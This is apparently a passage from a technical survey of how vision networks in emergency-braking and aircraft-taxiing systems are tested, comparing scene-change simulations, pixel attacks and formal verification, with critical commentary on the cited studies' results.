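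For step 4, Dreossi and colleagues pasted a car into pictures of a desert road. They spread 1,000 test points over the three parameters with a lattice sequence, in which the i-th point is (i/1000, {iα}, {iβ}). α and β are irrational numbers, and the braces keep only the part after the decimal point, so the points never fall into a repeating grid. They then interpolated between the results to map where each network fails. On 300 random pictures, the map's predictions differed from the actual results for 8.67% of pictures with AlexNet and 17.33% with Inception-v3.

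AlexNet tended to miss a car in the middle of the road and recognise one in either lane. In one run, the moving car started at 27 miles an hour, 45 metres from a car in the middle of the road, and the margin was −23.86. When the researchers put the other car in the right-hand lane and changed nothing else, the margin rose to 9.09. In another run, at 31 miles an hour and 56 metres, a move to the left-hand lane raised it from −24.38 to 12.41. (The large negative values presumably mean that the simulated car carried on through the obstacle for some 24 metres.)

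AlexNet may have been relying on a spurious feature, the usual position of cars on roads, since moving a car to the middle of the road does not change the correct label. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that AlexNet's training data included too few pictures of cars in that position. However, moving the car sideways also changes the background behind it, which could have caused the error instead.

The region of uncertainty depends on the brakes as well as the camera. At 25 miles an hour, the car crashed from 40 metres away, with a margin of −24.60, but from 45 metres it stopped with 7.67 metres to spare, and the researchers mark the classifier's error in the second case as benign. A real car can stop from that speed in roughly ten metres on a dry road. A controller that braked hard as soon as the radar picked up the obstacle, at 30 metres, would probably have avoided the crash despite the same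 misclassification.

### A distant car and a near one

Inception-v3 got two pictures wrong in the 2018 paper, and Dreossi and colleagues label only the one with the near car a potential hazard. Under the 2-metre rule, a designer could ignore the error about the distant car but would need to correct the one about the near car.

The 2017 study also simulated the whole system with an isolated error that Inception-v3 made on a near car, probably the one in the 2018 picture. The car was 4.88 metres away, well within radar range, so the brake did not use the classifier's output. At 4 miles an hour or more, the moving car crashed even with perfect perception, and below that speed it stopped in time despite the error. The error about the near car was therefore also harmless with this particular brake, though it could be dangerous in a car that has only cameras.

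The errors that caused crashes occurred between 30 metres and the simulation's 60-metre limit. Judging by the figures for individual runs, the sampled pictures showed cars up to 200 metres away, so only about 15% of the sampled distances fell in this band. The researchers sampled the whole range before narrowing it down. Searching only the region of uncertainty from the start would have made better use of the 1,000 pictures.

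### Whether harmless errors need a defence

In a later journal version of the 2018 paper, Dreossi and colleagues argue that a network does not need to resist a pixel perturbation if the resulting error causes no failure of the whole system. Resistance requires computing power and training effort, and both are scarce in small embedded devices. They would therefore use these resources for inputs that are meaningful as scenes and that lead to system failures. This approach, which they call semantic adversarial learning, also includes training on failures found in simulation and judging a network by the requirements of the system around it.

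The argument combines two separate ideas. The first is that an error can cause a crash only inside the region of uncertainty. This holds whether the error comes from altered pixels or an odd scene, so by this reasoning, missing a distant car outside the region is as harmless as a pixel attack there. The second idea, which Hamdi and colleagues share, is that scene changes are more likely than pixel attacks to occur naturally. Only the second is a reason to put scene changes first, and the brake simulation does not measure how often either kind of change occurs.

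The concession that pixel attacks still matter for security is therefore a significant one, because an attacker can wait until the car is 40 metres from an obstacle. Step 2 of the search already covers such an attacker, since it assumes that every answer is wrong, whatever the reason. The region of uncertainty therefore also shows a designer where resistance to pixel attacks is necessary. The brake experiments changed positions and brightness but included no pixel attack inside the region, so they cannot show whether scene changes or pixel attacks would have fooled AlexNet more easily there.

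Whether an error counts as harmless also depends on what the requirement leaves out. If a classifier reported an obstacle in every picture, the car would never break a rule against hitting the car in front. But it would brake when the road ahead was clear, and the driver behind might not react in time. The two extreme assumptions also do not cover every pattern of errors. A controller might cope with a classifier that is always right and with one that is always wrong, yet fail with one that changes its answer from picture to picture. The search would miss starting conditions that lead to this kind of failure, because they lie outside the region of uncertainty.

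### Retraining a cow detector

Dreossi and colleagues built a second emergency brake in Udacity's driving simulator. A small network labels each camera picture "cow" or "not cow", and the car brakes when the label is "cow". The researchers trained the network on 800 road pictures and tested it on another 200, where it was 95% accurate. They then moved the cow up to 4 metres to either side, rotated it and changed the strength of red in the picture. These changes produced a cluster of errors and one isolated error. In most of the simulations they ran with the misclassified pictures, the car hit the cow.

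Dreossi and colleagues next added the misclassified pictures, which they call counterexamples, to the training set and retrained the network. They report that it reached about 92% on the validation pictures, but that the car still hit a cow placed in one of the difficult positions. The impact was slower because the retrained network detected the cow sooner and the car began braking earlier. A slow impact counts the same as a fast one under the collision rule, so a requirement that included impact speed would have reflected the improvement.

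The researchers conclude that retraining on some counterexamples may not be enough to remove them all, but this may be a very weak test of retraining. They describe the counterexamples as the pictures in the original test set that the network had misclassified, and 95% accuracy on 200 pictures leaves only about ten. Five versions of the network had reported accuracies of 0, 0.11, 0.67, 0.77 and 0.89 on the counterexamples, all equal or close to multiples of one ninth. If there were nine counterexamples, they made up about 1% of the new training data.

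Those five versions came from an attempt to change the training loss. With two possible labels, the loss was

max(0, k + score of the wrong label − score of the right label).

When k is 0, training penalizes the network whenever the wrong label has the higher score. When k is −0.1, it penalizes the network only if the wrong label's score is more than 0.1 higher, so training concentrates on confident mistakes. Changing k from 0 to −0.1 raised accuracy on the counterexamples from 11% to 89% and lowered it on the original test set from 69% to 50%. Dreossi and colleagues consider this trade-off promising, though preliminary.

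A less encouraging possibility is that the network leaned slightly towards one label for almost every picture, and that label happened to be right for most of the counterexamples. When k is −0.1, a network that gives both labels a score of about 0.5 receives no penalty, so training has nothing to correct. Its log loss, which also takes confidence into account, would be about 0.69 (ln 2), and every version scored between 0.68 and 0.70.

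### One car detected as three

The brake experiments identify scenes where an error matters but reveal little about why the network made it. Fremont and colleagues investigated the cause of one error in SqueezeDet, a network that draws a box around each car it detects. They again generated the pictures in Grand Theft Auto V. They report precision, the share of boxes that match a real car, and recall, the share of real cars that get a matching box.

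Fremont and colleagues trained the SqueezeDet network on 4,000 pictures, each showing one to four cars. On general test pictures, it had a precision of 83.1% and a recall of 92.6%. Precision was 85.7% at noon in sunshine and 72.8% at midnight in rain, while recall stayed between 92% and 95%. On rainy nights, the network drew more wrong boxes but missed hardly any more cars. They suspect the training set had too few rainy nights.

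In one picture, SqueezeDet drew three boxes for a single car seen from behind at a slight angle, which gave a precision of 33.3%. To find the cause, the researchers wrote variants of the scene in Scenic and generated 150 pictures from each.

| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Model and colour of the car | 80.3% |
| Slight changes to position, heading and colour | 62.8% |
| Background | 50.5% |
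| Background, model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position and angle, without limits | 67.5% |
| Position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| Position, with the car still close | 53.1% |
| Position, with the car still close and at the same apparent angle | 52.4% |
| Position and model, with the car still close | 58.6% |

Varying the car's model and colour in the original street brought precision almost back to normal, but across many streets the same change raised it only from 50.5% to 61.3%. The original street was apparently an easy place to detect most other cars, so variations around that single picture exaggerated the role of the particular car. The researchers would have missed this if they had changed only one feature at a time.

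In the later variants, with the apparent angle fixed, precision was 58.9% for cars at any distance and 52.4% for close ones. Fremont and colleagues take this as confirmation that closeness matters. Precision was 53.1% for close cars of the original model and 58.6% for close cars of various models, and they call this effect of the model small. However, the two differences are nearly the same size, 6.5 and 5.5 percentage points, and with 150 pictures in each set, neither is far above what chance could produce.

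Retraining gave stronger evidence. The researchers replaced 400 of the 4,000 training pictures and tested the new networks on 400 general pictures.

| Replacement pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| The misdetected picture, cropped, flipped and blurred | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Close cars | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

Training on altered copies of the failed picture made the network worse, presumably because it learned too much about one scene. Training on new scenes with close cars improved it, though recall fell slightly. Adding the shallow angle to the scene description made the description narrower and removed most of the gain. The training set had evidently contained too few close cars, but a better score on general pictures does not prove that closeness caused the original mistake.

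SqueezeDet's extra boxes might not matter to an emergency brake that reacts to any detected obstacle. Recall was at least 98.6% in every variant, so SqueezeDet almost always found the car, and the brake would still have stopped the vehicle. The extra boxes could matter more to a system that plans a path around other cars, since it might swerve to avoid one that does not exist.

### Extracting rules from many failures

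Fremont and colleagues chose by hand which features to vary. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) automated this step in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, again using SqueezeDet and the same game. They wrote four Scenic programs for difficult traffic situations and generated 950 scenes from each. They recorded each scene's parameters and whether the detector succeeded, then used an algorithm to search for combinations of parameters associated with failure.

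Kim and colleagues used two algorithms, decision trees and anchors. A decision tree splits all the scenes with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car is more than 9 metres away, until successes and failures are mostly separated. Each path through the tree is a rule. The anchors algorithm starts from a single scene and searches for a few conditions that are enough to keep the result the same when everything else varies. To test a failure rule, the researchers added it to the original program as a constraint, generated 500 new scenes and counted the failures.

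| Situation | Failures before | Failures with the rule | Conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car intruding over a striped traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | Map coordinate x at most −200.76; car within 8.84 metres; one particular model |
| One car partly hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | 7:30 or later; any weather except "neutral"; first car within 11.3 metres |
| Three cars merging, with the sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | "Neutral" weather; 8:00 or earlier; one car's heading and another's colour |
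| A car cutting in while another crosses the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% | Three particular models; colour ranges for two of the cars |

These are the best results from several versions of the method. For the traffic island, the other versions raised failures to between 67.4% and 73.0%. Some versions also grouped scenes by which units were active in one of the network's layers. This helped find rules for success but usually not rules for failure, because no single pattern of activity covered more than 27.6% of the failures in any of the four situations.

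Failure is defined differently here than it would be in the brake study. Kim and colleagues counted a scene as correct if its F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was above 0.8. A scene with a lone car, correctly detected, and one extra box scores 0.67 and counts as a failure. A scene with four cars scores 0.86 and counts as correct even if the detector misses one car completely, provided it makes no other mistake. For emergency braking, the scene with the extra box should count as correct and the scene with the missed car as a failure.

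### What such a rule proves

When Kim and colleagues set the parameters for new scenes themselves, the failures followed. This shows that the rules do more than describe the old data, and that the three conditions together make failure more likely in the traffic-island situation.

However, they do not account for most of the failures. The programs choose among the game's 14 car models with equal probability, so a rule that requires one model can apply to at most 7.1% of the original scenes. Even with a failure rate of 87.2%, those scenes make up no more than about 18% of all the failures in that situation. Kim and colleagues report that the rule covers 69.2% of the original feature space, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.1% limit. The rule for the car cutting in requires three specific models at once, which happens about once in 2,744 scenes, even before counting the colours it requires.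 That rule probably comes from a single failed scene among the 950.

The test also does not show that every condition in a rule contributes. At the junction, the best rule for success and the rule for failure both require a time of 7:30 or later and any weather except "neutral", so those conditions cannot explain why the detector succeeds in some of these scenes and fails in others. The rules differ in distance, which must be at least 11.3 metres for success, and in a list of car models. Dropping one condition at a time and generating new scenes would show which ones matter, much as Fremont and colleagues did with their variants.

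The map coordinate is the clearest example of a condition that stands for something else. For the traffic island, the only condition for success is that x is at least −198.1, and applying it raises the share of correct detections from 65.3% to 89.4%. Detectors don't receive map coordinates, so the network cannot be responding to x itself. Kim and colleagues point out that the camera never moves in this situation, so the condition amounts to the other car being more than 11 metres away. They conclude that the detector does worse with near cars, which they call counter-intuitive.

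But with a fixed camera, the coordinate also varies with the car's place in the frame, the part of the street behind it and how much of the picture it fills. Any of these could be the cause, but an algorithm limited to the recorded parameters will select whichever of those fits best. Moving the camera to other streets would help to separate the possible causes, because if distance is responsible, cars within 9 metres should cause errors there too. There is already some evidence for distance. The failure rule for the junction, which is at a different place on the map, also picks out near cars. Fremont and colleagues varied the location and found slightly lower precision for close cars, and their network improved when they added close cars to its training.

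Some causes of failure are missing from the table of parameters. Grand Theft Auto V adds pedestrians to the street automatically, and Kim and colleagues could neither remove them nor record where they were. At the junction, pedestrians often appeared near the camera, and SqueezeDet often mistook them for cars. The researchers suspect this is why anchors, their best method in the other three situations, did worse than decision trees there. If the game put more people on the street at certain hours, a rule about the time of day could predict these failures well even though the light did not cause them. Kim and colleagues planned to move to a simulator such as CARLA, which lets the tester control what appears in the scene.

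## An aircraft taxiing system tested both ways

TaxiNet is Boeing's experimental system for steering an aircraft down the centre of a runway using a camera. One group of researchers searched for its failures by changing the scene, and another attacked a much smaller network for the same task by changing the pixels. Both groups used the X-Plane flight simulator and let the network steer for the whole run, so an error counted only if it took the aircraft off course.

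### The camera, the controller and the requirement

The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. The network uses each picture to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A handwritten controller converts these two numbers into a steering angle.

Several networks are called TaxiNet. Boeing's has 24 layers, according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025). *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a similar industrial system whose network has about 100 layers and more than two million weights. The network in the pixel attack had only 32 units in its hidden layers.

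Boeing's requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, started many runs up to 8 metres away from it, so they used a weaker version. Within ten seconds the aircraft must come within 1.5 metres of the line, and it must then stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds. If c(t) is the cross-track error at time t, the specification margin is

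max over s from 0 to 10 of [ min over t from s to 30 of ( 1.5 − |c(t)| ) ].

The inner part finds the worst moment after time s, and the outer part picks the most favourable s. A later s leaves fewer moments in which something can go wrong, so the best choice is always 10. The margin is therefore 1.5 metres minus the largest distance from the line between the 10th second and the 30th. Here are two invented runs:

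| Time in seconds | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, metres from the line | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Run B, metres from the line | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Run A passes because its lowest margin is 0.3, at 10 seconds, when the aircraft is 1.2 metres from the centreline. Run B drifts to 2.1 metres at 20 seconds and fails with a margin of −0.6. Under Boeing's original rule, both runs would fail with a margin of −4.5 because they start 6 metres from the centreline.

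### Four thousand runs

Fremont and colleagues ran the tests with VerifAI, the companion tool to Scenic. For each run, a sampler picks a scene from a Scenic program, X-Plane simulates it, and a monitor computes the margin. VerifAI records each run's scene parameters and margin in a table.

The program varied six parameters: the aircraft's position along the runway, its position across it, its direction, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft started anywhere in the first 2,000 metres, up to 8 metres from the line and up to 30 degrees off course, between 6 am and 6 pm. Two thirds of the runs had no rain. The researchers had also included a tyre mark on the runway but dropped it because it made almost no difference.

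Boeing did not at first tell the university researchers which images it had used to train the network, so they had to find its weaknesses without that information. After they had drawn their first conclusions, Boeing gave them the training details, and they trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from the copy, which behaved much like the original.

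In over 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. Random sampling was enough to find failures, but explaining them was harder.

### Early light, an intersection and a shadow

Because there were only six parameters, the researchers could plot the margin against each one. The aircraft nearly always passed in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning. They attributed the early failures to dim light.

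Performance was fairly even along the runway except for starts between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the aircraft typically veered off with a margin of about −30. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated pictures the crossing obscures both the centreline and the edge markings. This explains the most severe failures but only a minority of the total, since 7.5% of the starts fell in that stretch and 44.8% of all runs broke the requirement.

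At 8 am the aircraft did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the cloud. Brightness could not explain the poor results on clear afternoons, since the aircraft did very well at noon, the brightest time of day. Comparing pictures from different hours, the researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the frame shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

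They tested this explanation by fixing the aircraft's starting position, removing the clouds and varying only the time of day, once with shadows rendered as usual and once with shadow rendering switched off in X-Plane. With shadows, performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon, and without them the fluctuations disappeared.

This is a causal test because the researchers switched off the suspected cause, the shadows, and changed nothing else. Clear afternoons also differ from cloudy ones in other ways, including the colour of the light and the contrast of the runway markings, and any of these could have produced the pattern in the table, but they stayed the same when the shadows were switched off. The rules that Kim and colleagues extracted for SqueezeDet were not tested this way. The shadow test shows that shadows caused the fluctuations from that starting position, but it does not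 show how. The network might have responded to the shadow's edge as it would to a painted line, or the dark patch might have upset its estimates in some less specific way.

The researchers used another substitution to locate the fault within the system. They repeated the failed runs, giving the controller the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so they attributed the failures to the network, although a controller that smoothed out brief errors might have met it in some runs even with the network's estimates. Dreossi and colleagues had also assumed perfect perception for the emergency brake, and found crashes that no classifier could have prevented. The taxiing runs had no such unavoidable failures, because the researchers had chosen starting positions from which the aircraft could always reach the line in time.

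### What retraining repaired

Fremont and colleagues then trained new networks on images from their own Scenic programs, using as many images as the original training set had.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Trained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Trained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Trained mainly on difficult stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

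The random scenes came from the same program as the tests, and the evenly spread scenes came from Halton sampling, a low-discrepancy method. The first two new networks differ by only one point in how often they met the requirement, so chance could easily explain which did better. The fall from 3.9% to 0.6% in runs that left the runway is much too large to be chance, at least if each figure is based on about 4,000 runs. But each figure appears to come from only one trained network, and training another the same way might give a somewhat different result.

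Retraining removed the dependence on the time of day and the clouds, but the aircraft still had trouble at the intersection. For the last network in the table, the researchers therefore raised the share of scenes between 1,200 and 1,600 metres from 20% to 50%, and the share in the first 400 metres, another weak spot, from 20% to 35%. With this network, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it still typically strayed by several metres. The network did worse than the other two new ones over the rest of the runway, presumably because it was trained on fewer images from there.

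The researchers wrote that program by hand, but VerifAI can also learn where the failures are through cross-entropy sampling. This method generally starts with a broad distribution over scenes, tries a number of them, shifts the distribution towards those with the worst results and repeats. Starting from the generic program, the sampler located the intersection without a map. After about 1,200 runs of the network trained on random scenes, it had put roughly 79% of the probability on the stretch from 1,400 to 1,600 metres, up from 10%, with 16% on the stretch from 1,200 to 1,400 and 5% on the first 200.

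Further training on the kinds of scenes where the network failed did not improve it. The researchers took the network trained on random scenes, which had scored 82%, added 20% more images to its training data, and trained it further. Its score rose to 85% when the added images were random scenes, stayed at 82% when they came from the learned failure distribution, and fell to 73% when they showed only the intersection.

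Showing the network too much of the intersection does not seem to explain the fall. The added images raised the share of training data from the stretch between 1,350 and 1,550 metres to 25%, but the handwritten program that produced the 86% network also drew about 25% of its images from there. The training procedures differed in other ways. The researchers trained the 86% network from scratch and checked its progress on ordinary random scenes. In the augmentation experiments, they continued training an existing network and added images like the new training ones to the validation set, so a network that had become worse elsewhere could still have looked good during training. Either difference might have contributed to the fall, and the experiments do not separate them.

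Even the best version failed in 14% of runs, which the researchers say is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. They also note that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

### Pushing the aircraft off the runway with pixels

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained their own network for the same task. They cropped the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each camera picture, divided the rest into 128 boxes of 256 pixels, and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each box to get 8 by 16 grey values. They then shifted all the values so that their mean was 0.5, which makes the network less sensitive to the overall light level. In 400 ordinary runs, with four kinds of cloud and times between 9 am and 3 pm, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the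 line after 20 seconds.

An attacker needs a sequence of disturbances to make this system fail, because the aircraft takes a new picture every second and one bad estimate barely moves it. A pixel attack on a single picture, such as PGD, is therefore not enough. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence that ends in failure, using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. The program usually learns to control a vehicle, but here it learns to choose disturbances that make the vehicle fail.

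Choosing 128 pixel changes every second would make the search enormous. The researchers reduced the choice to a single number, δ, whose size limits how far each pixel may move and whose sign gives the direction in which to push the steering. Marabou, a program that proves facts about neural networks, then finds the best pixels for the job:

1. Ask whether some change of at most δ per pixel can shift the rudder command by at least ε.
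2. If the answer is yes, Marabou supplies such a change, and the next question uses a larger ε. If it is no, the next question uses a smaller one.
3. Stop when the largest possible shift is known to within 0.003.

Running ten such questions at once cuts the remaining range to an eleventh in each round.

To rank sequences, the search scores each disturbance by the logarithm of its likelihood under a bell curve centred on zero, so smaller disturbances score better. A sequence that ends without a failure incurs a large penalty. The published scores imply a standard deviation of 0.01, so a disturbance of 0.035 is 3.5 standard deviations from zero, and the attack needs one every second. This likelihood accounts only for the size of the disturbance, and real noise of that size would almost never have the pattern that Marabou computes. When Julian and colleagues replaced Marabou with the best of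 5,000 random patterns at each step, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres.

They counted a run as a failure when the aircraft was more than 10 metres from the line, at the runway's edge. The main search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and explores the promising branches further, gave these results when it could only choose between the largest disturbance in either direction:

| Largest change per pixel (0 to 1 scale) | Left the runway? | Seconds to failure |
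|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | No | – |
| 0.027 | No | – |
| 0.028 | Yes | 26 |
| 0.029 | Yes | 24 |
| 0.035 | Yes | 21 |
| 0.040 | Yes | 11 |

A change of 0.028 is about 7 brightness levels out of 255, close to the usual budget of 8, although here it applies to the reduced picture. At 0.040, the attack could push the aircraft off the runway by steering it left each second. At 0.035 that no longer worked, and the search found an attack that steered the aircraft right first and then sharply left.

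The swing helps because of the control law, which sets the rudder command to 0.015 times the estimated cross-track error plus 0.008 times the estimated heading error. If an attack adds a constant ε to the command and the estimates are otherwise correct, the aircraft settles parallel to the line at a distance of ε/0.015 metres. Holding it 10 metres out would take an ε of 0.15. A smaller disturbance can still succeed if it changes direction at the right moments, much as small pushes can build up a pendulum's swing. With six disturbance sizes to choose from, the search found a longer sequence of this kind, in which the aircraft weaved across the line for 46 seconds before it left the runway.

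That sequence scored worse than the 21-second one, although the two sizes that produced the 21-second sequence were among the six. The search had therefore missed a more likely failure. Deep Q-learning, a slower method that trains a second network to choose disturbances from any starting position, found a better-scoring sequence with six sizes but a worse one with two. Adaptive stress testing is good at showing that a failure exists, but neither search is guaranteed to find the most likely one.

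### Why the gaps between dashes were vulnerable

To see what the attack changed, Julian and colleagues converted the altered values back into full-sized pictures. The attack darkened the thin lines at the runway's edges until they were hard to make out, which suggests that the network relied on them. The attack affected the steering most at 14 and 15 seconds, as the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes.

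The researchers then ran the same attack from different points along the runway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed the centre line in a gap between dashes, and stayed on the runway when it crossed at a dash. A likely reason is that a nearby dash clearly marks the centre and is too bright for a change of 0.035 to hide. In a gap, the network has to depend more on the faint edge lines, which a change of that size can nearly erase. The researchers had optimised the attack for only one starting point, and a new search from another point might have found a different way off the runway, so the experiment does not show that aircraft crossing at a dash are safe.

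### Comparing the two lists of failures

In the scene tests, the system failed in early light, at the intersection, when the aircraft's shadow was present, and from extreme starting angles. The pixel attack succeeded by darkening the edge lines and exploiting the gaps between dashes. At the intersection, the crossing runway hides the centreline and edge markings that the pixel attack also obscured or avoided. Both methods therefore showed that steering fails when the markings give too little information.

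The shadow and the early light appear only in the scene tests. A strong shadow darkens part of a picture by far more than 0.04, so a pixel attack with these budgets could not have reproduced it. None of the six scene parameters could fade the edge lines without changing the rest of the runway. A seventh parameter for worn paint might have revealed a weakness like the one the pixel attack found.

The tests differed in nearly every respect, so these lists do not show that the methods reveal different flaws in one network.

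| | Scene tests | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A copy of Boeing's | A small network with 128 grey inputs |
| Stretch of runway | Starts over 2,000 metres, including an intersection | Runs of up to 200 metres |
| Starting position | Up to 8 metres and 30 degrees off | Near the centre for the main search |
| Failure | More than 1.5 metres from the line after 10 seconds | More than 10 metres from the line |

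The last row affects the numbers most. With a budget of 0.020, the attacked aircraft counted as safe because it stayed within 5 metres of the line, but it may well have broken Boeing's 1.5-metre rule. The threshold of 0.028 would probably be lower under that rule. The pixel results are most comparable to the 9.1% of scene-change runs that left the runway, rather than the 44.8% that broke Boeing's rule.

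Even random noise can cause failures under a strict enough requirement. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every value of the reduced picture and started the aircraft 5 metres off the line. The system was required to bring the aircraft within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres of taxiing, with 90% likelihood, and it failed to do so. This is consistent with the earlier result with random patterns, in which the limit was 10 metres and the noise may have been weaker.

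### The small network in altered scenes

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, later tested the small network, or a close relative of it, by changing the scene, which gives a better comparison. They looked for every starting position from which the aircraft would leave the runway. They divided position and heading into a grid of about a million points, rendered the camera picture at each one and recorded how the network would steer. They then worked backwards from the runway's edge, finding the points that lead to it, then the points that lead to those, and so on. For the rule of staying within 10 metres, the calculation gives the lowest specification margin that a run from each point will reach. It took 6.5 hours, whereas the researchers estimate that simulating a run from every point would have taken 67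 days.

One group of unsafe starts was unexpectedly large. In the morning, the network mistook a painted marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft towards it and off the edge. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a patch the colour of the runway, the aircraft taxied normally. It also taxied normally at night, when the marking was too dark to see. When they gradually brightened only the marking in the night picture, the error in the estimated position grew. A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find this failure once.

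Darkness did not always help. From another starting position near the left edge, the aircraft went off the runway at night because the network could not make out the centreline, but it had no trouble in the morning.

A pixel attack within the usual budget would have missed the failure caused by the marking, since painting a bright stripe takes a much larger change. So the small network has at least one weakness to scene changes that its pixel tests did not reveal. It does not seem to be sensitive to shadows as Boeing's network is. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found that the aircraft's evening shadow had no significant effect on it and that clouds made little difference. They attribute the result with clouds to the averaging of pixels. The averaging may also explain the result with shadows,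 because it uses only the brightest sixteenth of each box, and a shadow that covers part of a box leaves the bright pixels unchanged.

### Proofs over generated pictures

Simulations can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. A proof would have to cover every picture the camera might take, and nobody can write down the set of all pictures that look like a runway. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a generator, a network that turns a position, a heading and two other numbers into a picture. The two other numbers account for differences between pictures taken from the same position, such as whether a dash is in view. They then joined the generator to the small taxiing network to make a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which is small enough to analyse.

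The researchers divided the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated picture could cause, then used these to find every cell the aircraft could enter next. They proved that an aircraft starting within the runway's edges, with a reasonably small heading error, will stay on the runway. If it starts within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the line, it will also reach a small area around the centre within 16 seconds and remain there.

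The guarantee holds only for pictures that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from one 200-metre stretch and left other weather and times of day to future work. They measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one, and the worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of an edge line. But that check covers only the conditions in the training images. If those images do not include a misleading side marking, the proof does not cover an aircraft that meets one. The proof also treats time as a series of steps, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) analyses the same system without that simplification.

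Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained a generator that is about the same size as the 2021 one but reproduces unseen taxiing images more accurately. Its structural similarity score is 0.904, against 0.849 for the earlier generator, where 1 would be a perfect match. They turned to emergency braking instead of repeating the taxiing proof, since others had already verified that version. One input to their braking generator is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so a proof can cover a stated range of lighting.

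Applying this design to taxiing could in principle extend the guarantee to other times of day. Shadows might still be a problem, because the design ties the geometry of the picture to the vehicle's position and uses the lighting input mainly to adjust the picture's appearance. A shadow that moves across the frame also changes the geometry. Akinwande and colleagues also acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects any of these generators to the real camera.

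### A spurious feature or a gap in the data

Watson and colleagues returned to Boeing's own network and produced the clearest figures on light. They divided a set of Boeing's images into bright and dark ones, and the network put the heading in the correct category for 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They then built a model that moves the aircraft step by step and draws each estimate at random, according to how often the network made that estimate from that position. With this model they computed the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line within 40 steps, assuming it starts on the line and pointing along it at least 90% of the time.

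| Light in the first and second 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure would have hidden the cause. In the dark, when the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight, the network also reported a turn to one particular side more often than the correct heading. A controller can average out errors that go both ways, but a constant error steers the aircraft off the line. With the steering rule that Katz and colleagues give for the small network (−0.74 times the cross-track error in metres, minus 0.44 times the heading error in degrees), a constant heading error of 2.5 degrees would hold the aircraft 1.5 metres from the line. The model may even underestimate the danger, because it draws a new error each time, while on a real runway the same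 poor light can cause the same mistake for many seconds.

Dim light hides the markings that the network needs, so those failures require no spurious feature. The shadow could be a spurious feature, but only if its position in the training images correlated with the right answer. The camera and the shadow both move with the aircraft, so at any given hour the shadow's position in the image depends on the aircraft's heading but not on its distance from the line. A network trained on images from a single afternoon hour could therefore have learned to estimate the heading from the shadow, and would then have been wrong at other hours.

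The evidence suggests that the network did not use the shadow to judge its heading. If it had, it should have done worse when Fremont and colleagues switched shadows off. Instead its performance became steady, and it had already done well in the late morning, before the shadow came into view. More likely, the training data had too few images of the shadow for the network to learn to ignore it. Retraining on scenes from all hours removed the problem without adding to the number of images. That result fits this explanation but does not rule out the other, because varied hours would also have broken any link between shadow and heading.

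The two explanations partly overlap. If the training images contained few shadows, almost every long, straight edge on the tarmac would have been a runway marking, and the network could have learned to treat any such edge as one. The gap in the training data would then have led the network to rely on a spurious feature. The small network's response to the side marking is direct evidence of something like this, because the aircraft steered towards the marking and the error grew as the marking became brighter. Nobody has done the matching test for the shadow, which would be to move it across the picture while keeping the sun and the aircraft still, and see whether the network's estimates move with it.

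## Rotations and lighting changes treated as bounded perturbations

Rotating a photograph by ten degrees usually changes its pixels far more than any pixel limit allows, but the rotation can have its own limit. Some researchers therefore treat rotations, shifts and lighting changes as bounded perturbations. They search for failures within those bounds and train models against them, much as they would with pixel changes. If this works, scene changes and pixel changes may differ only in degree.

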